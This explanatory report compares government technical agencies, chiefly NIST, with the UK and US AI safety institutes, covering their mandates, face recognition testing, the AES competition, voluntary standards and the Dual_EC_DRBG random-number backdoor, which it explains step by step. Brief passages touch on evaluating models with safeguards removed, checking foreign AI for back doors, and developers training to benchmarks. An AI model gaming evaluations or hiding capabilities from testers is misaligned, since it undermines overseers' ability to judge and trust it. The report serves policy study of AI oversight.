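# Government technical agencies as precedents for AI safety institutes

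## Technical agencies and AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and researches the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. States have run laboratories that maintain units of measurement for well over a century, and have since added weapons laboratories, factory inspectorates, authorities that certify aircraft and a centre that helps companies defend against hackers. Such a body can become a technical authority, whose expert judgement others rely on whether or not it can enforce that judgement. The older agencies had to learn how to do this, and some of them failed badly, so their record is useful to anyone designing or judging an AI safety institute.

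### What the institutes do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, and three initial jobs: evaluating advanced models, driving basic research on AI safety, and sharing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The government argued for a state body partly on the grounds that companies did most of the testing of advanced models themselves and no outsider could verify the results. It also argued that tests touching on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold. The document states that the institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe and is not responsible for decisions to release one.

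A year later the AI Safety Institute reported that it had evaluated 16 models and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies working with it. Its automated benchmarks ask a model hundreds of questions to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model in depth through realistic scenarios. In human uplift studies, which resemble randomised trials, novices or students use the AI on a potentially harmful task and researchers measure whether it helps them. The institute stressed that the results are not "government safety certificates", and it withholds some of them because they contain sensitive material.

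Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a pivot away from "safety". In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported. By late November the center's website gave its name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI remains in use, even in some of NIST's news items.

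NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that are broader than AISI's in some ways and narrower in others. The center leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It examines foreign systems for back doors and helps industry develop voluntary standards, which are technical specifications that become binding only when a law, contract or purchaser requires them. Its duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is closer to trade promotion than to testing. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased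 models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do.

Both institutes see unreleased models only because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, agree to show them. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill, and that this access has come under threat. The British government said in 2024 that it would give the institute a basis in an act of Parliament. In 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's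 safeguards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham pressed the heads of AI companies on the risks at the end of November 2026, asking them to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

A testing body without such agreements can examine much less. New York State launched its own programme in November 2026 with more than 80 scientists and access to a publicly supported computing centre, but it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

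The institutes' lack of regulatory powers was deliberate. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that have a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office, set up in the same period, does some of the same testing but also enforces a law across the EU market. Resources varied widely within the first wave. In 2024 the British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The paper also records the main criticisms of the model, which are that the institutes specialise too narrowly, may duplicate existing bodies such as standards developers, and might be less impartial because of their closeness to industry.

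### Six roles

Government technical agencies do different kinds of work under similar-sounding names. The practical difference lies in whom they can compel, and when.

| Role | What the body does | Example | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurer | Establishes a quantity by a method others can repeat | NIST sells materials of certified composition, against which laboratories check their instruments | Nobody |
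| Standards body | Brings experts together to agree a specification | RTCA, a US non-profit, publishes guidance on writing software for aircraft | Nobody, though a regulator may accept the standard as proof of compliance |
| Adviser | Gives government its expert judgement | The UK's Climate Change Committee advises on cutting emissions | Nobody; ministers may reject the advice |
| Inspector | Examines work already under way and enforces legal duties | A British health and safety inspector orders a factory to stop using a dangerous machine | The firm, once work has begun |
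| Licensing regulator | Decides whether an activity may begin | The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation grants or withholds the licence for a reactor site | The firm, before work begins |
| Accident investigator | Finds out why a failure happened | The US National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of an air crash | Witnesses and holders of evidence, but nobody has to adopt its recommendations |

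A regulator, in the strict sense, is a body with legal power to set or enforce rules, or to approve or stop activities. Inspectors and licensing authorities qualify, but the other agencies do not. The two differ in when they act and in who bears the burden of proof. An inspector has to find the fault. Under prior approval, an activity may not begin until a regulator has accepted the evidence for it, so the company has to show that its plan is safe enough, and delay hurts the company more than the state. Accident investigation usually belongs in a separate body, because investigators may have to conclude that the regulator made the mistake.

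AISI measures and advises. For example, it sent a letter of advice to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026, which the government published the next day. CAISI measures and contributes to standards. Neither body inspects or licenses anyone, and the British committee that wants an AI regulator does not propose that AISI become one. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee's plan is for ministers to decide which risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a new body to enforce the result.

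### The five precedents

NIST is a precedent for CAISI and also the agency that houses it. Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and it still maintains the country's measurement standards. It also publishes technical guidance on subjects such as cybersecurity, and private companies can generally choose whether to follow it.

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons. Contractors run and staff all but one of them, an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). It lets the government keep rare specialists on public work for whole careers without putting them on civil service pay.

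Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. It advises companies and public bodies on defending their networks and helps victims of serious attacks, while other authorities issue fines and orders.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 in Great Britain. Its inspectors can enter a workplace without warning and stop dangerous work immediately, and its own laboratories supply scientific evidence.

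The aviation agencies compared here are the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). A new airliner may not carry passengers until an authority has certified its design. None of the three has enough staff to check every drawing, so they rely on delegating checking or approval work to the manufacturer's employees.

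Four questions apply to each of these agencies: how it built its expertise, how it earned authority with the people who had to act on its findings, how it stayed independent of politicians and the industry it dealt with, and how it came to have legal powers or why it did without them. Choices that help with one of these tend to make another harder. Recruits from industry bring knowledge that a civil service cannot develop quickly, but they raise the risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Legal powers secure access, but a company may tell an adviser things it would hide from a prosecutor. AISI already faces the first of these tensions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top technical people into government even though private companies pay more.

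### What earlier comparisons concluded

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published *Mission critical* (2023) for the Bletchley summit. The briefing compared AI with medicines, food, finance, transport, energy and communications. It found no perfect analogue, but every regulatory regime it examined was supported by statute, and none treated voluntary adherence to agreed standards as sufficient. It recommended powers for regulators to demand information from AI companies and to place conditions on developers in advance.

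In 2022 the Civil Aviation Authority spent or received about £140 million and had 1,270 full-time staff, while the Office for Nuclear Regulation had about £90 million and 671 full-time staff. The government had committed £100 million over 18 months to the Frontier AI Taskforce, from which AISI grew. That was roughly £67 million a year, not far below the nuclear regulator's budget. The larger difference was that the Taskforce's money was a one-off sum, while the regulators had permanent budgets. The government has since added £120 million for AISI in the October 2026 budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

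The finding about statute deserves some caution because the briefing started from sectors that have regulators, and regulators always rest on statute. Its sample leaves out NIST and the NCSC, which matter a good deal to their industries without regulatory powers. The briefing does present one body without such powers, the Climate Change Committee, as a model for watching AI risks, because the committee is independent of government, accountable to Parliament and able to take a long view. It also warns that governments for decades treated the known danger of climate change as a question for further research and put off regulating it. An institute that only produces research could give ministers the same excuse to delay regulating AI.

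*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Most concern arms races, treaties and international bodies. A newer group deals with domestic safety regulation and treats the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FAA as possible blueprints. These works favour a single external oversight body, with a clear mandate and its own deep expertise, that would monitor a system through development, testing and deployment. Some propose that private auditors check a company's governance and security under public supervision, while public bodies evaluate the most safety-critical models. Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic", but the optimism concerns regulators, and AISI and CAISI are not regulators. The works are therefore more useful to a legislature drafting a law than to the director of an institute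 that has to operate without one.

Hatz also disputes the common objection that nuclear technology and AI are too different for any comparison to help. They do differ, since AI is software that changes fast, private companies lead its development, and there is no consensus on its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. But a precedent can still supply concepts, make a bold proposal thinkable, or show what would fail if copied. The last use depends on the differences between the two technologies.

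### How far a precedent can serve as evidence

Five precedents are a small sample. Several authors in Hatz's review acknowledge that nuclear technology poses a harder version of this problem, because its history happened only once and cannot be compared with one in which people chose differently. They also warn that the historical record may be biased.

The sample also over-represents agencies that survived. NIST is more than a century old, so its practices look like the reason it has lasted, but agencies with similar practices may have closed. A study of existing agencies would omit the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave the US Congress respected technical advice from the 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Much like an AI safety institute, it had expert staff, a reputation for balance and no regulatory powers.

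It is also hard to tell how much an agency has improved safety. Workplace deaths in Britain have fallen steeply since 1974, and HSE can fairly claim some of the credit. But coal mining, shipbuilding and heavy manufacturing shrank over the same decades, and workers who moved from mines to offices became safer regardless of what inspectors did. In aviation, better engines, radar and flight simulators arrived alongside stricter certification, so it is hard to isolate the effect of certification.

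Evidence about how agencies succeed or fail is stronger than evidence about their overall effect. Inquiries, audits and court records often show step by step how an agency missed a danger, who knew what, and which rule or incentive stood in the way. Comparing one agency before and after a change, such as gaining a new power or losing a laboratory, holds more things constant than comparing countries. Applying these lessons to AI still needs a separate argument. A certified aircraft design stays in service for decades, while developers replace a leading AI model within months, so an approval process that takes years would finish after the developer had withdrawn the model.

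## How NIST sets measurements and standards without regulatory powers

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards because American measurements were unreliable. The size of a gallon varied from place to place, and manufacturers sent precision instruments to Germany or Britain for calibration. The Bureau kept accurate units and compared other instruments against them. In 1988 Congress renamed it NIST and gave it the added job of helping companies develop and use new technology.

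Much of NIST's influence still comes from making measurements that others can check. It sells certified samples of materials such as steel, blood serum and peanut butter, each with a certificate giving the measured value and its uncertainty. A laboratory that gets a different answer from the same sample has found a fault in its own instrument or procedure. Few laboratories are legally required to buy the samples, but a steelmaker whose results disagree with NIST's will struggle to defend them to a customer. This authority depends on people trusting NIST's measurements and standards. That trust was at risk in 1953, when politicians attacked its findings on a battery additive, and again in 2013, when reporters linked the National Security Agency (NSA) to a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST had standardised.

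A good standard can go unused. When much of central Baltimore burned in 1904, fire crews came from other cities, but many of their hoses did not fit the local hydrants. The Bureau collected more than 600 types of hose coupling and helped the fire-protection profession agree on one. A century later, NIST surveyed 48 large American cities and found the standard hydrant connection in only 18 of them. Replacing hydrants costs money, and no one had required the cities to do it.

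### The face recognition tests

NIST's face recognition tests are the closest thing in its history to the work of an AI safety institute. Companies submit software, government scientists run it on data the companies have never seen, and NIST publishes the scores. NIST runs the tests to help federal agencies and the police decide where and how to use the technology. It tested every two to four years until 2017, when it began accepting software at any time because companies wanted more frequent results, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). The programme was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023 and is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

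Any organisation in the world may enter NIST's face recognition tests free of charge. The *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) sets the terms for the test of searches in large databases. The developer sends encrypted, compiled software, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST promises to protect the software as a trade secret, use it only for the test and give it to nobody else without written permission. In return, it publishes every result under the developer's name. A company cannot withdraw once NIST has received the software, so it cannot pull out after seeing a bad score. When the biometrics company Iris ID first entered in March 2026, its best placing was 112th, which the trade publication Biometric Update reported in *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

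NIST does not give developers access to its test images, which come from real government work and include police mugshots, visa photographs and pictures taken at border crossings. It also does not let developers train their software on the images, because customers normally use a product as delivered. The secrecy and size of the collection make it hard to tune software to the test, but a company that submits a new version every few months can still see which changes raised its score.

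The software turns each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold *T*, the software declares a match. It can go wrong in two ways:

- False match rate (FMR) = pairs of different people scoring *T* or more ÷ all pairs of different people
- False non-match rate (FNMR) = pairs of the same person scoring below *T* ÷ all pairs of the same person

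Raising the threshold *T* reduces false matches but increases missed ones, so a developer could make either rate look excellent by ignoring the other. NIST therefore fixes the false match rate. For each algorithm, it finds the threshold at which, for example, one in 100,000 comparisons of different people produces a match. It then measures how often the algorithm misses a true match at that threshold and ranks developers by that rate.

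Searching a database is harder than comparing two photographs, because every stored face is another chance of error. If each comparison has an independent false match rate *f*, a search of *N* faces produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With *f* at one in a million and 1.6 million mugshots, that probability is about 80%. Reducing it to 0.3% requires an *f* of roughly one in 500 million. Some algorithms do not search by making separate comparisons, so NIST measures searches in a separate test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that in early 2025 the best system on a mugshot database of that size missed about one true match in 2,000 with false alarms held to 0.3%.

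The table gives missed matches in the one-to-one test in October 2026. The figures come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, Neurotechnology's summary of NIST's results for 451 developers. Neurotechnology competes in the test.

| Photographs compared | False match rate held at | Best miss rate | Median miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
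| Border photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo with self-service kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

In 2020 the best miss rates on visa photographs and mugshots were between 0.25% and 0.35%, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. Mugshots are now close to a solved problem, but many products still do poorly on kiosk photographs, in which people often look down or stand partly out of the frame. Mugshot results alone are therefore a poor guide to how the software performs at an airport gate.

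The most influential result came from *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. It used one threshold per algorithm for everybody, as working systems do, whereas many academic studies had compared groups at equal false match rates, which hides any difference in false matches. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality photographs, they were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also two to five times higher for women than for men. Miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is one cause, although the study did not test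 causes. The gap in false matches was avoidable, since a few developers supplied search software with no detectable gap.

Face recognition systems still produce more false matches for some demographic groups than for others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares false match rates for 50 groups defined by region of birth, age and sex. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that, in the March 2025 results, the top-performing system produced 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The federation warns that ratios between small groups are noisy and that wrongly labelled photographs can inflate them. The chief scientist of one leading company told it that the racial gap in practice is nearer 1.5 times. The gap has narrowed in successive versions of some developers' systems and grown in others.

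Developers care about the rankings. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French biometrics company, issued a press release announcing its place among the top performers. Grother and colleagues thought that developers took part mainly to reduce missed matches overall, and NIST planned to report results in a way that would also push them towards equal false match rates. NIST can do little more than this. It cannot withdraw a product with a large gap in these rates or control how the police use a good one. The federation counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026. In one of them, police relied on a grainy picture of a man in a hood, and Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. NIST's 2019 study did not use surveillance images.

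### Choosing an encryption standard by open competition

NIST also has to choose between rival designs, and its choice of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the best-known case. In the 1990s American agencies protected unclassified data with the Data Encryption Standard of 1977, whose 56-bit key had become too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days by trying one after another. The NSA had also influenced IBM's design of the old standard in secret, and cryptographers suspected for years that it contained a hidden weakness.

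NIST therefore chose the replacement in public. It announced its plan in January 1997, took comments on the criteria, and called for designs that September. Each entry had to encrypt data in blocks of 128 bits with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Its designers had to publish it in full and let anyone in the world use it without royalties if it won. NIST would judge entries first on security, then on cost, including speed and memory, and on qualities such as simplicity and the ability to run on many kinds of hardware.

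Fifteen entries from 12 countries met the requirements, and NIST invited everyone to break them. The competing teams had the skills and a strong motive to find one another's mistakes. Cryptographers found an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. In August 1999 NIST named five finalists: MARS from IBM, RC6 from RSA Laboratories, Serpent, Twofish, and Rijndael by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Nobody found a practical attack on any of the five. NIST judged that Serpent had a larger security margin than Rijndael, but Rijndael ran fast on everything from smart cards to servers, and NIST chose it in October 2000. NIST published the standard in November 2001, and it then took effect for federal agencies. The NSA approved it for classified information in 2003, and companies around the world adopted it voluntarily.

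The competition cost NIST little because outsiders did much of the testing, and the losing teams could read why they had lost. An AI institute could choose evaluation techniques the same way, by publishing candidate tests and paying people to show how a model could cheat on them. A competition to test the models themselves would be harder to run. A cipher can stay secure after its design is published, but developers guard their leading models, and it is dangerous to publish an attack that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen.

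### How voluntary standards become binding

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) was compulsory for federal agencies from the start, because federal law requires them to follow this class of NIST standard. Most of NIST's other guidance becomes binding only later, when someone else decides to require it.

Government purchasing is the most direct way that NIST standards become binding. Department of Defense contracts require companies to protect sensitive information according to NIST publication SP 800-171, so a machine shop that wants to make aircraft parts has to follow it. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can be sued for fraud. In November 2025 the department began adding formal compliance assessments to new contracts.

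Regulators also cite voluntary standards in their rules, which makes the cited text legally binding. A 1995 act directs federal agencies to use standards from private consensus bodies where practical instead of writing their own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor owners to follow engineers' codes for pressure vessels. Regulators gain a ready-made text that industry already knows, which matters because rulemaking can be slow. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports that a new workplace safety standard can take the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration 10 to 12 years, even though it builds on the work of consensus bodies.

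The Cybersecurity Framework has spread by several of these routes. In 2012 Congress failed to pass a law on the security of power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure. President Obama then ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework with industry, and NIST published it in February 2014 after public workshops. It groups security work into functions such as protecting systems, detecting attacks and recovering from them, and companies use it to compare their current security with their target. In 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. Ohio passed a law in 2018 that gives a company a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to the framework or another recognised standard. Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021.

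State laws have also begun to refer to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 at the request of Congress. The framework sets out how organisations can govern, map, measure and manage the risks of their AI systems, and a 2024 supplement applies it to generative AI. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company can escape liability for a violation it discovers through its own internal review if it substantially complies with the supplement or a comparable framework. Montana's 2025 law on AI in critical infrastructure requires operators to consider NIST's framework when they write their risk policies. Colorado included a similar defence in its 2024 act on high-risk AI, but legislators postponed the act in 2025.

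These laws give companies a reason to read the frameworks and cost the state very little, but they are a weak guarantee of safety. Both frameworks describe outcomes and leave the level of performance to the user, so two companies can claim to follow the same text with very different levels of care. The Texas law also refers to the most recent version, so an edit by NIST changes the legal defence in Texas without a vote there. In 2025 the White House asked NIST to remove several topics, including misinformation, from the AI framework, which suggests that it might want to use that power.

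### Investigating without enforcing

NIST can also bring about rule changes by investigating failures. In August 2002 it began investigating the collapse of the World Trade Center. That October Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act, which let NIST enter sites, obtain records and summon witnesses after building disasters. NIST does not assign blame or write building rules, and litigants may not use its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Engineers and owners can therefore speak with less fear of liability.

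The investigators examined 236 pieces of steel from the wreckage, collected thousands of photographs, interviewed more than 1,000 survivors and rescuers, and simulated the impacts and fires on computers. They concluded that the aircraft cut some columns and knocked the fireproofing off others. The fires then weakened the bare steel until the floors sagged and pulled the outer columns inwards. NIST published its final report on the towers in 2005 with 30 recommendations.

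NIST could not enforce the recommendations from its World Trade Center investigation, so others had to act on them. In the United States a private body, the International Code Council, writes model building codes that states and cities may adopt. Its 2009 codes included 23 changes in line with NIST's recommendations. New office towers above 420 feet needed an extra stairway or lifts designed for evacuation, and tall buildings needed wider stairs, more firmly bonded fireproofing and protected lifts for firefighters. The changes came eight years after the attacks and mostly did not apply to existing towers. NIST still influenced how Americans build skyscrapers, because it could explain the collapse in detail and an established code-writing process could take up its recommendations. AI has no equivalent of that process yet, and CAISI has no power comparable to NIST's in building investigations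 to obtain evidence from developers after an accident.

### For and against a non-regulatory host

NIST's face recognition tests support the idea that companies will share things with a body without legal powers that they would keep from a regulator. Hundreds of developers have submitted their software, including Chinese companies that an American bill proposed to bar from the test. The developers took little legal risk, because NIST had promised to use the software only for testing and had no power to fine them.

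An agency that only measures can publish a method before it is perfect, while a regulator needs one that will survive a court challenge, because companies that fail it lose money. Years after the first study, NIST still calls its summary measures of demographic gaps drafts, and it can revise them whenever somebody finds better ones.

One weakness of NIST's face recognition testing is that the agency cannot require companies to take part. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people in a collection of mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, when it advised 99% for police work. A neutral test would have settled much of the dispute, but Amazon had not submitted Rekognition by the time of NIST's 2019 study, on the grounds that a cloud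 service did not fit the format. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some companies still do not take part.

Test questions are harder to keep secret when the system being tested is a frontier AI model. NIST can run a face recognition program on its own computers, but the largest AI models usually run on their developers' servers. Test questions may therefore pass through the developer's systems, and an institute has to rely on contracts or special arrangements to keep them secret.

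Reaching consensus is also slow. AES took almost five years from announcement to standard, even though it had a single, well-defined purpose. Large companies can pay engineers to attend standards meetings for years, which few universities or campaign groups can afford, so the resulting consensus may favour the companies. Narayanan and colleagues recommend that professional organisations set up funds to help others take part. NIST's funding is modest for the range of work it does, at around $1 billion to $1.3 billion a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*.

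On balance, the record suggests that a non-regulatory body should develop the tests, but that participation should not depend on goodwill once the results matter. The state can get developers to take part without making that body a regulator. It can refuse to buy models that have not gone through the tests, or pass a law requiring developers to submit their models for testing.

### Whether AI evaluation is ready for standards

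American politicians already expect standards from CAISI. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte said that its model evaluations would give sector regulators a "regulatory toolbox", MeriTalk reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted it to concentrate on standards because that is what NIST does well. Whether CAISI can set them depends on how well anyone can measure the properties that matter in an AI model.

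Face recognition was comparatively easy to test. Every pair of photographs has a right answer, the software stays fixed during the test, and the images come from the settings where the software will be used. A question such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon has no known right answer to check against. The result depends on which tools the tester gives the model, how hard the tester works to draw out its abilities, and whether the developer has switched off its safeguards. The developer can also change the model or its safeguards after the test. Narayanan and colleagues say AI standards have been slow to arrive because there is no agreed definition of AI and because the technology changes so fast that a standard tied to one type of system may soon be useless. NIST conceded in the AI Risk Management Framework that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure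 AI risk.

Some parts of AI testing are ready to be standardized. Evaluators could agree now on what every test report must contain, including the exact model version, the state of its safeguards, the tools and number of attempts allowed, and the score's statistical uncertainty. They could also follow a common procedure for tests with a checkable outcome, such as whether a model broke into a computer the testers had set up. Both steps would let one institute repeat another's work, and NIST earned its authority over physical measurements through this kind of repeatability.

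After 25 years of government tests of face recognition, Grother and colleagues found that nobody had formally specified how large a demographic gap was tolerable in any use of biometrics. Setting that limit is a judgement about who should bear the harm from errors, which better measurement doesn't settle. If a legislature wrote one of today's AI benchmarks into law as a pass mark, developers would have a reason to train for the benchmark, and the number could stay in the statute long after the benchmark had stopped measuring anything useful. A legal duty to report tests in a common format would be safer, because the format can stay the same when the tests change.

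## Protecting findings from political and intelligence pressure at NIST

NIST's findings can stop a company from selling its product, and its standards protect much of the world's data, so businesses, politicians and intelligence agencies have had reasons to influence both. In 1953 a cabinet secretary forced out the director of what is now NIST over a set of product tests. Half a century later the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, gave NIST a design with a suspected secret weakness, and NIST made it a standard. The pressure in 1953 was public, so people could organise against it, but few people knew the extent of the NSA's influence on the later standard until 2013.

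### The battery additive AD-X2

In the 1920s, car batteries often failed because hard lead sulfate crystals built up on their plates, and small firms sold powders that supposedly cured the problem. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, began testing these powders early in the decade and first condemned them in 1925. In 1947 a Californian businessman, Jess Ritchie, began selling another one, AD-X2. It was mostly Epsom salt and Glauber's salt, ingredients the Bureau had seen many times before.

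The Bureau usually avoided naming brands, because a manufacturer could complain of unfair treatment. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's official history, this meant that when the Bureau condemned a whole class of products, any maker could say that its own was different. Ritchie said this of AD-X2, hired a retired Berkeley chemistry professor as a consultant, and collected testimonials from customers. *Time* reported that the Bureau tested AD-X2 three times and found it worthless each time. According to the historian Joseph Martin (2025), the Bureau's scientists thought customers were happy because the instructions told them to clean the battery's terminals, top up the liquid and charge it slowly, which can revive a weak battery without any powder.

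In February 1953 the Post Office relied on the Bureau's tests to bar Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. Sinclair Weeks, President Eisenhower's new Secretary of Commerce, had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He persuaded the Postmaster General to suspend the order. In late March one of Weeks's assistant secretaries asked the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks said that the Bureau had ignored "the play of the market place" and that he had the right to choose the heads of his department's agencies.

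The news broke on 31 March, and scientific societies began to coordinate protests the same day. Hundreds of Bureau staff threatened to quit, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024). On 17 April Weeks announced that Astin could stay while the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, reviewed the Bureau and its tests.

In June Astin testified before the Senate's small business committee but failed to persuade its Republican members. They asked why experienced mechanics and fleet managers kept buying a useless powder, since these customers "can't be all fools", as the chairman put it. Astin replied that a laboratory test was more informative than a field test, because too many other things vary at once in the field. The Bureau's case also depended on statistical methods that were then new and hard to explain to senators. Martin considers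 the senators' question reasonable, but Astin would not guess at an answer without market research. An AI institute could face the same argument from a company with millions of satisfied users.

The Academy's committee reported in the autumn that the Bureau's tests were "excellent" and that AD-X2 was "without merit", according to Physics Today. Weeks kept Astin, who ran the Bureau until 1969. At about the same time, though, the Post Office dropped its fraud order for good, which allowed Ritchie to go on selling AD-X2. It did so partly because the Senate committee regarded the powder's value as an open question.

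No law had protected Astin. Congress had created a visiting committee of outsiders to oversee the Bureau, but it could only advise, and its members had considered using the dispute to install a director they liked better. Weeks backed down because much of the staff might have left with Astin and scientists outside government had quickly organised against the dismissal. The Academy's review then gave him a respectable way to do so. The review could also settle the technical question, because the Bureau had kept data from repeated tests that outsiders could examine.

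Astin's manner also helped. His predecessor, Edward Condon, had resigned in 1951 under attack from the House Committee on Un-American Activities, and Martin thinks a more outspoken director than Astin might have lost. Even so, the Bureau lost about 2,000 staff to new military laboratories, partly because of the affair. One physicist proposed making the Bureau an independent agency if it could not be safe from commercial pressure inside the Department of Commerce, but NIST is still part of that department.

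### The random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption needs secret keys that nobody can guess, and computers usually make them with a random-number generator. The generator starts from a short secret value and stretches it into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who can work out the generator's internal state can predict the rest of the stream, including any keys made from it.

In June 2006 NIST published a guideline, SP 800-90, that approved four generators. The NSA had supplied one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve whose points can be added together. It is easy to multiply a point by a number, but practically impossible to recover the number from the result. If *s* is the secret state and x( ) means "take the first coordinate of the point", each round works like this:

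- new state: *s*′ = x(*s* · *P*)
- output: x(*s*′ · *Q*), with 16 of its 256 bits removed

The weakness is that whoever chose the two points may know a number *e* for which *P* = *e* · *Q*. That person can take one block of output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, which yields a list of candidates for the point *s*′ · *Q*. Multiplying the right candidate by *e* gives *e* · *s*′ · *Q* = *s*′ · *P*, whose first coordinate is the generator's next state. A little more output shows which candidate is right, and that person can then predict every later number. Nobody else can do this, because finding *e* from *P* and *Q* is practically impossible.

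The standard did not explain how the NSA had chosen the points. The NSA could have removed the doubt by deriving them from a public formula that gave it no way to choose *e*. The standard allowed users to generate their own points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the published ones.

Cryptographers had already criticised the generator in 2006 for being slow and producing slightly uneven output. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a cryptography conference how the hidden relation would work, but they did not accuse anyone of planting it. NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG in its guideline for another six years.

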